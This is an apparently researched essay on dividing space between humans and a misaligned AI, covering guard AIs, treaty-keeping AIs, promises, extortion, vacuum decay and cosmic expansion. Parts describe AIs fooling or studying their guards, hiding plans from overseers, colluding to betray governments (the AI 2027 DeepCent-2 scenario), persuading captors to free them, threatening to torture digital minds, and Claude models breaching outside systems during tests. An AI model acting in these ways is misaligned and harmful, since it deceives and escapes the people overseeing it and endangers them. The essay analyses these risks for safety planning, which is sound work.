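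People could also ask the guards to enforce private contracts. Andy's guard could then make Andy run the copies of Earl from the start. News of this would still take over two million years to reach Earl, but Earl would no longer have to rely on detecting cheating that late.

The guards would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and all time, to be well below one. If a billion galaxies had 200 billion star systems each, there would be 2 × 10²⁰ guards, and each guard's chance of ever failing would have to be well below 1 in 2 × 10²⁰. Forethought suggests that backups, error correction and formally verified software might make this possible. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, so it wouldn't help if the specification left out something important.

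Forethought admits that identical guards could all share one fault, and that using many designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. If each design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, using a single design means a 1% chance that every settlement loses its guard at once. With 100 designs, each protecting a hundredth of the settlements, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, but most settlements would almost certainly keep working guards. Many designs are better against an AI that seizes neighbouring stars, because the other settlements could contain it, but a single design is better against a weapon that could destroy everything from anywhere.

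It might be better still to put three guards of different designs in each settlement and have them act by majority. If their flaws were independent, the chance that two or more were flawed would be 0.03%. But a clever AI that had learned to fool one guard would find the others easier to fool.

The rules themselves are another risk. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress forever, while somebody will find a way around rules that are too narrow or rewrite ones that are too easy to change. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send the guards new rules, for example after a vote. An AI could try to forge such a message, or to win the vote by making more copies of itself. The discussion of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* raises a similar worry about people cloning themselves to claim more resources, and the post's author suggests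 counting all clones as one person. That would work for identical copies, but an AI could make a trillion slightly different ones, and somebody would have to decide which counted.

Extensive surveillance would also make the future worse for people who value privacy or self-government. Forethought says it would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow rules.

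### Whether a misaligned AI would accept a guard

A misaligned AI would have to let a guard stronger than itself into its territory. The guard could restrict its factories, search its computers and forbid it to build a better version of itself. Territory appeals to an AI because an AI that has it doesn't have to rely on humans to keep paying it, but this AI would have to rely on the guard for everything.

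The AI might still accept guards, because they would protect it too. Without them, an AI with a small share can hold out only where defending takes far fewer resources than attacking. If every human settlement had a guard that prevented attacks on the AI, the AI would be safe even where attacking was easy. An AI that already has a distant, well-defended galaxy would gain much less from guards. The AI is most likely to accept them when it is close to humans, which is also when humans need them most.

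It is harder to be confident that the guard would stay in control. The AI could spend millions of years studying how the guard reacts, and it would only have to succeed once. A guard with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

Arriving first would help, because a guard that controlled the first factories could inspect everything they made. Forethought warns against sending the guards later, since a settlement might outrun or overpower them. In the earlier example of a 30-gram payload that doubles its mass every year, a guard that arrived 45 years late would face a billion tonnes of machinery.

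Humans also have to be able to build the guard, which means reliably giving a superintelligence a narrow mandate and keeping it to that mandate. If they can do that, they have solved much of the problem that left them with a misaligned AI. Guards are therefore little use if humans hand over territory immediately. They make more sense if humans promise the territory now and hand it over only once they know how to build a guard they trust.

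The AI would have reason to distrust a guard that only humans had designed, since the guard might carry secret orders to seize the AI's grant. The AI would probably insist on inspecting the design, and it could later exploit any weakness it found.

### AIs built to keep a treaty

The two sides could make their forces loyal to the agreement, instead of placing a guard over them. Forethought describes how this might work, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A government would train an AI to enforce a constitution. The government would then build all its police and military robots to obey that constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that didn't. It would store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that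 they still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could confirm that all of the other's police and military AIs were loyal to the treaty. That would require a much better understanding of how AI models work internally, which Forethought thinks is possible in principle. Distance would then matter less, because a government's own military AIs would refuse an order to break the treaty.

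A misaligned AI, however, would have no separate army to bind to the treaty, because its soldiers would be copies of itself or machines it had designed. Making all of them loyal to the treaty would mean replacing the AI wherever it controlled anything dangerous, which would leave the original with its wealth but no way to defend it. The AI might agree if humans disarmed in the same way.

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a deal of this kind. In one of its two endings, a Chinese AI called DeepCent-2 secretly tells its American rival, Safer-4, that it is completely misaligned, wants to accumulate computing power and pursue research tasks forever, and would happily betray China for a share of space. Safer-4 is stronger, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. For a few per cent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 would also let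 Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government.

Neither AI trusts the other, so together they design a new one, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it receives later. They also design chips that can run only this AI, and both countries gradually replace their old chips with the new ones. They don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of the chips on each side run treaty-keeping AIs, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat the AIs running on most of its own chips.

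Both sides replace their chips at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway, but the weaker side is still vulnerable early in the process. Earlier in the scenario, the American company has five times as much computing power as the Chinese one. If chips are a fair measure of strength, the American side could break the treaty and expect to win until about 40% of each side's chips were new. At that point, its old chips would only match its own new chips and all the Chinese chips combined. An AI with a small share would have to trust the stronger side during this period, or persuade it to replace its chips first.

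The scenario makes the deal easier for humans by giving them a more capable AI that is on their side. Consensus-1 is safe only if Safer-4 can spot any flaw that DeepCent-2 builds into it. If Safer-4 were secretly misaligned too, the two AIs could use the same mechanism to divide space between themselves and leave humans out. *AI 2027* describes its alignment team as unsure whether Safer-4 is aligned, and presents the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation.

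The mechanism also depends on controlling chip production, which is easier on Earth because a few factories make the most advanced chips. Once DeepCent-2 had factories around its own stars, it could make chips that could run any program. To prevent this, Consensus-1 would have to travel with every probe and control every new factory, which would make it a nightwatchman.

Dividing space according to strength also gives each side a reason to become as strong as possible before negotiations start. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* recounts a similar argument from the *AI 2040* supplement, that people who expect bargaining power to decide who gets what will compete for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk.

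### Whether a promise would bind the stronger side

If no guard or treaty-keeping AI were available, the weaker side would have to rely on the stronger one to keep its word. Sceptics think this is hopeless. The Aztecs' claim to their gold, for example, didn't stop the Spanish from taking it. An AI that could take everything would give up an enormous amount by leaving humans a share.

Decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, offers more hope. On some theories, an agent should keep a promise even when it could safely break it, provided others could predict what it would do. Suppose humans hold an AI in a secure computer and will free it only if they expect it to keep a promise to leave them a share *s* of the universe. The probability that they free it is *a* if it would keep the promise and *b* if it would break it. An honest AI can then expect *a*(1 − *s*) of the universe and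 a dishonest one *b*, so the honest AI expects more only if *s* is less than 1 − *b*/*a*.

If humans want half the universe, dishonest AIs have to be less than half as likely to get out as honest ones. If humans can't tell the two apart, *a* equals *b* and an AI never gains by being honest. But a slight ability to tell them apart is enough to secure humans a small share. If humans freed 51% of honest AIs and 50% of dishonest ones, an AI would do better to keep a promise to give humans any share up to nearly 2%.

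Sceptics answer that an AI that is already free would care about its own case rather than the average. It would ask whether humans would have kept it locked up if it had been planning to betray them. With the resources of a star, it could reconstruct what its overseers had examined. If they never looked at the part of its mind that mattered, it could conclude that they would have freed it anyway and that it owes them nothing. An AI could also hide its plans in parts of its mind that humans don't understand.

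The sceptics add that anyone who understood an AI well enough to trust its promise could probably build one that shared human goals, and wouldn't need the deal. This is a strong argument against relying only on a promise from an AI that humans barely understand. It is weaker against a guard with a short list of rules, because those rules may be much easier to write down and test than everything people care about. It also matters less if the misaligned AI already exists and humans need its help while they learn to build a better one.

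The best reply is that a promise may only have to last until breaking it stops being worthwhile. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. They warn that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what a dominant country could gain, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to stop pretending. They add that even a sincere government could change its mind once it had overwhelming power.

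The same difficulties apply to humans who promise to leave an AI's grant alone. Public opinion would be a poor safeguard. Patell and Guest point out that American voters may not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the voters benefit. A misaligned AI might have steadier goals than a government, but that reassures humans only if they know what those goals are.

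Patell and Guest's most promising category is what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that make a later attack very difficult or impossible. In space, distance could have the same effect. Two sides with well-defended galaxies far apart would have little need of each other's promises. They would rely on promises mainly while settlers filled a galaxy and built its defences, which might take a few hundred thousand years, far longer than any human treaty has lasted.

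Patell and Guest also note that modest reassurance may be enough to keep rivals from attacking when they are unsure of a country's intentions. For example, the AI from an earlier section that governed a tenth of all resources preferred peace if it was at least 80% sure humans would leave it alone, so raising its confidence from 75% to 85% would be enough to make it prefer peace.

Humans could also hold back part of the grant. The *AI 2040* supplement raises the possibility of distributing 10% of space's resources now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. That proposal is for people, but an AI's grant could follow the same schedule, and the AI would lose its later instalments if humans caught it cheating. An AI that discounts the future by 1% a year would value the second instalment at 37% of the first and the third at almost nothing, so the schedule would restrain it for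 about a century. A patient AI would have reason to behave for much longer, if somebody could stop it from taking the resources it hadn't yet received.

### What other parties could add

A third party could help enforce the division if it lived closer to the AI than humans did. A neighbour 100 light-years from the breach could respond within about 200 years, even if humans were in another galaxy. Forethought doubts that neighbours would intervene, because punishing an aggressor is difficult and takes a lot of resources, and each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others.

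If the other parties are also misaligned AIs, they may respect each other's property and ignore the humans'. Humans would then do best if the others needed them as an ally. Suppose strength depends only on resources. If two AIs had 45% each and humans had 10%, any two of the three could defeat the third, so each AI would need to stop the other from absorbing the humans' share. If one AI had 60%, the other two parties could not stop it even together.

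The division could be close to that limit in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027* with more competitors. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, Consensus-1 limits the AIs Agent-4 and Deep-2 to 25% and 50% of space resources, respectively, and the rest is distributed through human institutions. If Consensus-1 failed, humans and Agent-4 would have to stay united just to match Deep-2.

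An AI might also treat humans decently in case it later met aliens who cared about its past conduct, though meeting aliens is a more remote possibility. By leaving humans one galaxy out of a billion, it would give up a billionth of what it could have. If friendly trade with aliens would add 1% to its resources, a 1 in 10 million chance that this trade depended on its treatment of humans would be enough to make up for the loss. Sceptics reply that the aliens might not care, or that the AI could kill everyone, store copies of their minds and sell those to the aliens instead. The AI would also lose this reason for restraint if it became confident that it would never meet aliens.

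## How a rival could win or do harm without conquest

An AI that could not win a war could still take control of what humans hold, or ruin it, without sending a ship across the border. The defences described so far detect incoming objects and deflect or destroy them. They don't stop a message that humans choose to read, and they make it harder for humans to stop anything the AI does in its own territory.

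### Turning the human side's own AIs

Humans would depend on AI systems to run their telescopes, lasers and factories. A rival that gained control of those systems would not need to fight. It might exploit a flaw in the systems' software, persuade them to change sides, or tamper with the training of their successors.

AI models can already break into computers they have no permission to enter. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used login details leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. The models were still working on the exercises Anthropic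 had given them, so the incidents are evidence of ability, not of a plan to take over.

Millidge leaves hacking out of the analysis of war between galaxies, but expects the defence to win in the long run because cryptography strongly favours the defender when both sides are equally advanced. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs and adds almost no work for the defender. Suppose an attacker spent a galaxy's entire energy output for ten billion years on guessing keys, using a non-quantum computer that ran at 3 kelvin and used the least energy physics allows. It could try about 10⁷⁷ keys, roughly the number of possible 256-bit keys. If the defender switched to 300 bits, the attacker would need nearly 18 trillion times as long. A quantum computer would need far fewer guesses, but the defender could offset this by doubling the key length.

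But attackers usually go around the encryption, as Claude did with the leaked login details. Over millions of years, a careful defender might find and fix every flaw that allows this. In the first decades after a deal, human software would still be full of flaws, and the AI might be better than humans at finding them.

Millidge sets persuasion aside by assuming a unified civilisation that constantly corrects errors in its own thinking, so an idea is unlikely to turn one part against the rest. But the human side consists of billions of people and many AI systems, some of which may have goals of their own, and a misaligned AI could offer any of them a better deal than humans do.

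A rival AI might be able to win or do harm through conversation alone. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, imagine that a government receives an alien message containing an AI and runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, which seems a reasonable trade. Later it tells a guard whose daughter is dying that it can save her. If the AI has a 1% chance each year of talking its way out, it has an even chance of getting out within 69 years. A message without an AI could also be dangerous, because a compressed file needs a program to unpack it, and that program could be harmful.

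Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty, so anyone unwilling to take the risk has to destroy it. They would read it anyway, because they think the danger is very small and the possible benefit very large. That may be sensible when the sender is unknown, but it is much less so when the sender is an AI already known to have goals that conflict with ours.

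Distance gives humans some protection. By the time an attack from Andromeda arrived, the AI's knowledge of human software, if it had any, would be five million years out of date. Humans could also agree to accept only a thousand fixed messages, such as a notice that a probe has gone astray. Each message would then carry about 10 bits of information, too little for a harmful program or a persuasive speech.

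The AI's ability to win people over depends on how much contact it has with them. It depends little on the size of the grant, since sending a message takes hardly any energy. Paying the AI in goods keeps it from getting weapons, but also puts it in regular contact with the people who deliver the goods, whom it could then try to win over. An AI that held a distant galaxy would be far more powerful, but people could ignore it much more easily.

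### Extortion

A rival can make threats with resources that would be useless for an invasion. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob gives her $1,000. If Bob thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press it if he refuses, he loses less on average by paying. If Alice is committed to pressing it when he refuses, she gains on average by making the threat as long as she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that he will pay.

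A misaligned AI could be in a much stronger position than Alice. Suppose it has one galaxy and threatens to use 1% of it to create and torture digital minds unless humans give it ten unclaimed galaxies. Carrying out the threat would use up only a hundredth of a galaxy, so the threat is worth making if there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans will give in. The AI can do this without a weapon that can reach human territory, because it only needs to know what humans care about.

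Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people with good values could lose most of their resources to threats even if nobody carried one out, because they may be less willing to make threats themselves. Carrying out threats could also do enormous damage with few resources. Suppose a given amount of resources can produce suffering a hundred times as bad as the best use of those resources is good. Then spending 1% of all resources on carrying out threats would cancel out the good that the other 99% could do.

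Even intelligent agents may end up carrying out threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that one side may consider its threat credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. This could happen if they started with different beliefs about how such opponents behave, since no rule of rationality determines which beliefs they should start with.

The best protection is probably a policy of never giving in to threats, since an AI that expects humans to refuse has no reason to threaten them. Humans might benefit from being easier to predict than the AI. If it can predict them well, it will notice when they have committed to refusing, whereas they may mistake its own commitments for bluffs. But the AI might commit itself first, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no clear winner even when each side can simulate the other perfectly. If the AI were very far away, humans could also stop reading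 its messages. Threats can't influence people who never receive them, but this protects humans only if the AI knows they aren't reading.

Counterthreats help too. Suppose Bob has his own button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. She then needs a 71% chance that he will give in. Humans would have few counterthreats to use against a well-defended galaxy, and the most useful might be to withhold the part of the grant they haven't yet handed over. If they would cancel a final instalment of five galaxies as soon as the torture began, the AI would need about a one in three chance that they would give in, instead of 1 in 1,000.

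*Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that dividing humanity into independent settlements might make extortion harder. If the AI threatened a thousand settlements together, each would be tempted to refuse and hope that the others complied, and each would worry that complying would be useless if the others refused. But the AI could instead threaten the settlements one at a time, unless they had agreed to punish it together.

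Making the grant smaller reduces, roughly proportionally, the suffering that the AI can threaten to create. This is a reason to keep the grant small even if the AI is far enough away that a large one would pose little military danger.

### Weapons that would destroy both sides

The most extreme threat would be to trigger vacuum decay, which Sandberg mentioned as a danger to even the best-defended galaxy. It could happen only if the vacuum is metastable, meaning that the fields filling space seem stable but could fall into a lower-energy arrangement.

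It isn't clear that this can happen. The Standard Model, the current theory of particles, predicts a metastable vacuum, but only if it still holds at energies far beyond any that physicists have tested. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 20 of the 105 researchers identified as suitable. Their estimates of the chance that the vacuum is metastable averaged 45.6%, but seven said 70 to 95%, seven said 10% or less, and six said 50%, often because they thought nobody could know.

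The survey then asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven experts said there was no chance, and five put the chance at 90% or more. (Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8%, which must be a mistake, because the five high answers alone would bring the average of 20 to at least 22.5%.) Some of the sceptics argued that the hot early universe, or a violent event since then, would already have triggered decay if anything could. The five argued that a determined civilisation can eventually do whatever physics allows, perhaps with artificial black holes or a particle accelerator the size of the Sun. The sceptics' argument is convincing for ordinary collisions, which have happened countless times in nature, but less so for arrangements of matter that never occur naturally.

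An AI that wants resources would gain nothing by destroying every galaxy, including its own, but it might build a weapon capable of doing so as a deterrent. With one galaxy out of a billion, it could not hope to defeat all of humanity. But if it could credibly threaten to destroy everything when attacked, even that small grant would be secure. The weapon would also create a permanent risk of accident. A device with a one in a billion chance of going off each year would almost certainly go off within five billion years.

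The AI could also use the weapon for extortion, though humans would have good reason to doubt a threat that the AI could carry out only by destroying itself. The threat would be more credible if the AI was about to lose everything anyway, or if it valued human losses for their own sake.

Humans could also cause accidents. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that with enough independent civilisations in space, one will almost inevitably cause a disaster that ends them all. If each had a one in a million chance of ever triggering vacuum decay, the chance that at least one would do so is 0.01% for a hundred civilisations and 63% for a million. By this reasoning, billions of independent human settlements could be more dangerous than one AI that has been granted resources.

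Whether a smaller grant would help depends on how much energy it takes to trigger decay. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* guesses that it would take at least the energy of a star. If one star is enough, humans would be safer paying the AI in money than in territory, but they would gain little by giving it a star instead of a galaxy. The experts who thought decay possible generally expected that triggering it would be hard even for a civilisation with a galaxy's resources. If they are right, an AI with a galaxy might be able to trigger decay when an AI with only a star could not.

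In deciding where to put the AI, humans could use Sandberg's point that the expansion of the universe would shield the most distant regions. Light that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies now up to about 16 billion light-years away. If humans sent the AI more than half that far, this expansion would prevent anything it released after arriving from getting back to the Milky Way, though not from reaching human settlements in between.

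### Racing for unclaimed galaxies

Two sides that never attack each other could still waste a great deal by competing for territory that nobody owns. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists who land at a star, grow, and send out probes to claim others. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever lands first gets it. Colonists who devote fewer resources to speed fall behind, and after enough generations the only ones left at the frontier are those who devote everything to reaching the next star. At the very front, an average of only one of the probes that each colony launches survives to found another colony.

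A simpler calculation shows how such a race might affect a grant. Suppose humans and an AI divide one settled galaxy, and an equally valuable galaxy nearby is unclaimed. Each side wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of all resources spent on the race. Both value resources linearly, and each spends the amount that leaves it with the most resources in the end.

| AI's share of the settled galaxy | Share of the new galaxy it wins | Resources both sides use up, as a share of one galaxy |
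|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 50% | 50% |
| A tenth | 32% | 32% |
| A hundredth | 10% | 10% |
| A millionth | 0.1% | 0.1% |

*What a race for one unclaimed galaxy could cost*

In every row the AI spends all it has, because each unit it spends wins it more than one unit of the new galaxy. An AI that starts with a hundredth of a galaxy ends up with a tenth of one. If it starts with a tenth as much, both its winnings and the waste fall by about two thirds. The two sides would do better still if they agreed on the same division in advance and kept what they would have spent on racing.

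The calculation assumes that extra spending always wins more territory, but the speed of light may prevent that. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* estimates that probes travelling at 90% of the speed of light can reach 72% of the volume that light could reach, and probes at 99% can reach 97%. Going even faster adds almost no reachable volume, but it can still decide which side arrives first. On a journey of a billion light-years, a probe at 99.9% of the speed of light arrives about 9 million years before one at 99%, and launching it takes only 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram.

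Stopping could take far more energy. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion probe that weighs 15 tonnes if it must stop from 80% of the speed of light would weigh over a billion tonnes if it had to stop from 99%. With an antimatter rocket, it would weigh 3.2 kilograms. Launching a billion-tonne probe to each of a billion galaxies would take the Sun's entire output for nearly 60,000 years. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the energy the Sun has left, so a single round of launches probably wouldn't waste much of the universe. The greater danger is that colonists would repeat the race at every stop, as in Hanson's model. Forethought considers it unclear how much they could waste, partly because nobody knows how quickly they could extract most of a star's energy.

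Hanson's model also suggests that a side that cares only about expansion would end up with nearly everything. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) disputes this with an imaginary contest between Locusts, who only want to expand, and Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast at first and create the happy lives later. Their probes need a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, and chance differences between journeys would matter far more. The reachable universe is too small for this handicap to become important, and digital probes can correct copying errors that might otherwise turn some of the Eudaimonians' probes into Locusts.

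Hanson partly agreed in a comment on the post, but said that the strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. That is reassuring if humans launch their probes directly from home to distant galaxies, because the greediest colonists would then have few generations in which to pull ahead. But it is less reassuring if human settlers make new decisions at every stop, since many of them would rather enjoy their new star than use it to launch more probes, while an AI that cares only about expansion wouldn't be tempted to stop.

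### Suffering inside the AI's territory

The advantages that make a galaxy hard to conquer also make it hard to rescue anyone inside it. Forethought warns that a misguided or malevolent civilisation could create suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, and that outsiders might be unable to stop it. If a digital mind used about 20 watts, as a human brain does, the output of one star like the Sun could run 2 × 10²⁵ of them, more than two million billion for every person alive today.

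Most misaligned AIs, such as one that wants paperclips, would have no reason to be cruel, but they might cause suffering as a by-product if the programs running their factories and probes could suffer. A reader of the Reflective Disequilibrium post worries that every probe that runs out of energy might feel as if it were starving. The reply in the comments is that probes and industrial machinery do relatively little computing, so the minds that a civilisation creates on purpose would matter much more. That reply works for the Eudaimonians, who create happy minds on purpose. But a paperclip maximiser might create no minds on purpose, leaving only those that arise as by-products.

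Humans couldn't easily rescue suffering minds by force, because weapons that can wreck a star system would also kill those minds. Nightwatchman AIs could prevent the suffering if they were there from the start. Forethought suggests that these AIs might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had permanently separated the galaxies, because vacuum decay could then no longer spread from one to another. It accepts that this would leave suffering unchecked.

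Humans could also offer the AI resources in exchange for not causing suffering. If it doesn't care whether minds suffer, it should accept a small amount. But an AI that learns humans will make such deals has a reason to start making minds suffer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes trade from extortion by what each side would have done otherwise, and humans in another galaxy would have no way of knowing what the AI would have done. They would do better to make the treatment of digital minds a condition of the original grant and refuse to offer more later, although they would still have trouble checking that the AI was complying.

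Giving the AI less territory reduces the possible suffering proportionally, but even a single star leaves room for an enormous amount. Putting the AI far away protects humans from attack but makes it harder for them to protect anyone inside its territory. So people who care most about preventing suffering would have reason to give the AI goods and keep control of the computers, even if giving it a distant galaxy would be safer for humans.

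## What very long times do to the division

If humans and an AI finish their defences without a war, they could still go to war at some point in the billions of years that follow. Some dangers should fade in that time, because both sides eventually run out of weapons to invent and territory to settle, and the expansion of the universe may carry them out of each other's reach. Other dangers build up slowly, and even a tiny risk matters if it lasts long enough.

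### Fewer inventions and slower growth

New technology is the most likely cause of a sudden shift in power. That cause disappears at technological maturity, when a civilisation has discovered every important technology. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles in one slot.

The years before maturity are more dangerous, because whichever side reaches it first has an advantage until the other catches up. It is also hard to know when the search is over. Suppose a side knows only that it has found no new weapon for a million years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating chances from a track record alone, gives about a 50% chance of finding one in the next million. A complete theory of physics would justify more confidence, but neither side could be sure that the other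 hadn't found something it had missed.

The AI that drew level with humans after 27 years was growing at 30% a year, and nobody can keep that up in space. Settlers who spread in all directions at a constant speed fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so after *t* years their territory grows by about 3/*t* a year. That is 0.3% after a thousand years and three parts in a million after a million years. Both sides therefore end up expanding at much the same slow rate, however quickly their factories can copy themselves.

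The frontier stays open for a very long time, though. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light would need 30 billion years to reach half of the accessible galaxies, and 60 billion to reach 90% of them. Humans could stop an AI's growth much sooner, and without fighting, by settling the galaxies around it first. They would need to make sure those galaxies were empty, because, as Ord points out, a civilisation could expand unnoticed by delaying any activity visible from a distance in each galaxy it reached.

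### How the universe separates the two sides

Distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Ord puts the farthest that anything leaving Earth today can reach at 16.5 billion light-years. He estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit and that roughly three move out of reach every year. Other estimates are lower, partly because the faintest galaxies are hard to count. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach.

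The region that can be reached keeps shrinking. *The expanding universe* (2017) calculates that by the time the universe is 100 billion years old, everything now more than 92 million light-years away will be out of reach. Ord expects our own group of galaxies to be completely cut off in about 150 billion years, or in about 80 billion for spacecraft limited to 2% of the speed of light. After that, an AI in another group could not attack humans in ours, even if it wanted to.

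Expansion also makes retaliation impossible before it makes attack impossible, because retaliation can't start across the widening gap until the attack has already crossed it.

| Distance today | Last launch that the victim could answer | Last launch that could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | No limit | No limit |
| 10 million | 116 billion years from now | 128 billion years from now |
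| 100 million | 76 billion | 88 billion |
| 1 billion | 36 billion | 48 billion |
| 10 billion | Already past | 8 billion |

*Attacks at the speed of light, calculated from Ord's figures and ignoring the galaxies' own motions*

For most distances, either side could attack without fear of punishment during a period of about 12 billion years. This makes little difference to well-defended galaxies, which never depended much on punishment to deter attacks, but a galaxy with neglected defences would be in more danger than before.

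None of this helps if the AI is in the same group of galaxies as humans. Gravity holds the Local Group together, so the expansion of the universe will never separate its galaxies. Ord counts the Milky Way, Andromeda and 53 others in the group.

Andromeda is moving closer to the Milky Way. *Apocalypse When?* (2024) put the chance that the two galaxies merge in the next 10 billion years at slightly over 50%. *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used better measurements of Andromeda's motion and put the chance of a merger at 90%, probably in about 6.5 billion years. The remaining uncertainty about that motion allows anything from 65% to 100%. In the 2026 paper's simulations, the galaxies first pass each other in about 5.3 billion years, typically at around 94,000 light-years, less than the width of the Milky Way. Humans would then have about 10,000 years'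 warning of a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light, compared with 278,000 years at today's distance. After a merger, the two sides would share a single galaxy, where defenders have much less of an advantage.

By then there might also be more to gain from attacking. Computers need less energy to erase information when they are colder, so the same fuel could power more computing as the universe cools. Ord gives an upper limit of a trillion times as much in 500 billion years. Other researchers question the benefit of waiting, and nobody knows whether hardware could work at such temperatures. A patient AI would therefore have a reason to save its fuel instead of using it for war, but it would also have a reason to want the fuel that humans had saved, which would stay within its reach in the Local Group.

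### Whether the separation will happen

These dates assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. However, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, has found signs that dark energy is weakening. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and that the cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that the team has misinterpreted its data.

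Several groups have checked the result for mistakes. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that no single dataset accounts for it, though its strength depends on which data researchers combine. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, also don't quite fit the leading theory. But Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in a universe where dark energy was constant on average. Because matter is spread unevenly, one of the 20 would have measured something consistent with DESI's values.

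If dark energy faded enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, there would be no limit on how many galaxies either side could reach, and the AI would never be cut off. If the expansion reversed, all the galaxies, including the AI's, would come back together. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted one model of dark energy to the data and found a 93.8% preference for a future change that might end in collapse. That figure depends on the model being right, so it is not the probability that the universe will collapse, but it is a good reason not to treat separation as guaranteed when deciding how much to give an AI.

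### A universe cut in two

Even complete separation would solve only part of the problem. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner imagines the extreme case in *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*. Humans live in one half of a universe and an AI in the other. Humans choose the AI's goals at the start, then neither side can affect or observe the other until the end of time. If the AI cares only about what its actions cause, it has no reason to kill the humans or seek power over them, because nothing it does can change what happens in their half.

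The wall protects only the humans' half, and the AI's half could still go badly. Humans might give the AI goals that leave out most of what they value, and they could not correct the mistake later. Turner expects that most such mistakes would leave the AI's half worthless rather than full of suffering, since an AI would need fairly specific goals to create humans and harm them. But the AI could simulate people and torture them, and under some decision theories it might do so as part of a threat, even with no causal contact between the halves. One of Turner's readers objects that how much this matters depends on how much humans care about places they will never see.

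Another reader warns of a new kind of deception, in which the AI seems to do well in its own half and humans are tempted to let it operate freely in theirs. Humans could make the same mistake with a grant. An AI that has lived quietly in a distant galaxy for a billion years may have had no good opportunity to attack, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave as a neighbour.

Turner is clear that this is not a proposal. The real universe is also less favorable, because the two sides would have to get through billions of years of contact before the wall separated them.

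### Small risks that add up

If the chance of war is one in a million each year, war is more likely than not within 700,000 years. A 90% chance of peace until the Local Group is cut off would require an average yearly risk below about 1 in 1.4 trillion, which is far lower than any human institution has achieved.

The risk can start higher than that if it falls quickly. If it begins at 1 in 1,000 a year and halves every century, the chance of war ever happening is only about 13%. If it halves every thousand years, the chance is 76%. So the early centuries matter most, provided the risk keeps falling. If it instead levels off at 1 in a billion a year, war is practically certain before the separation.

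The risk of war might fall over time through something like what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use those years to make themselves secure for the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. Two sides could do the same with a peace. If the periods began at ten years and doubled each time, with a 1% chance of war in each, the two sides would need only 34 periods to reach 150 billion years and would have about a 71% chance of getting there without a war.

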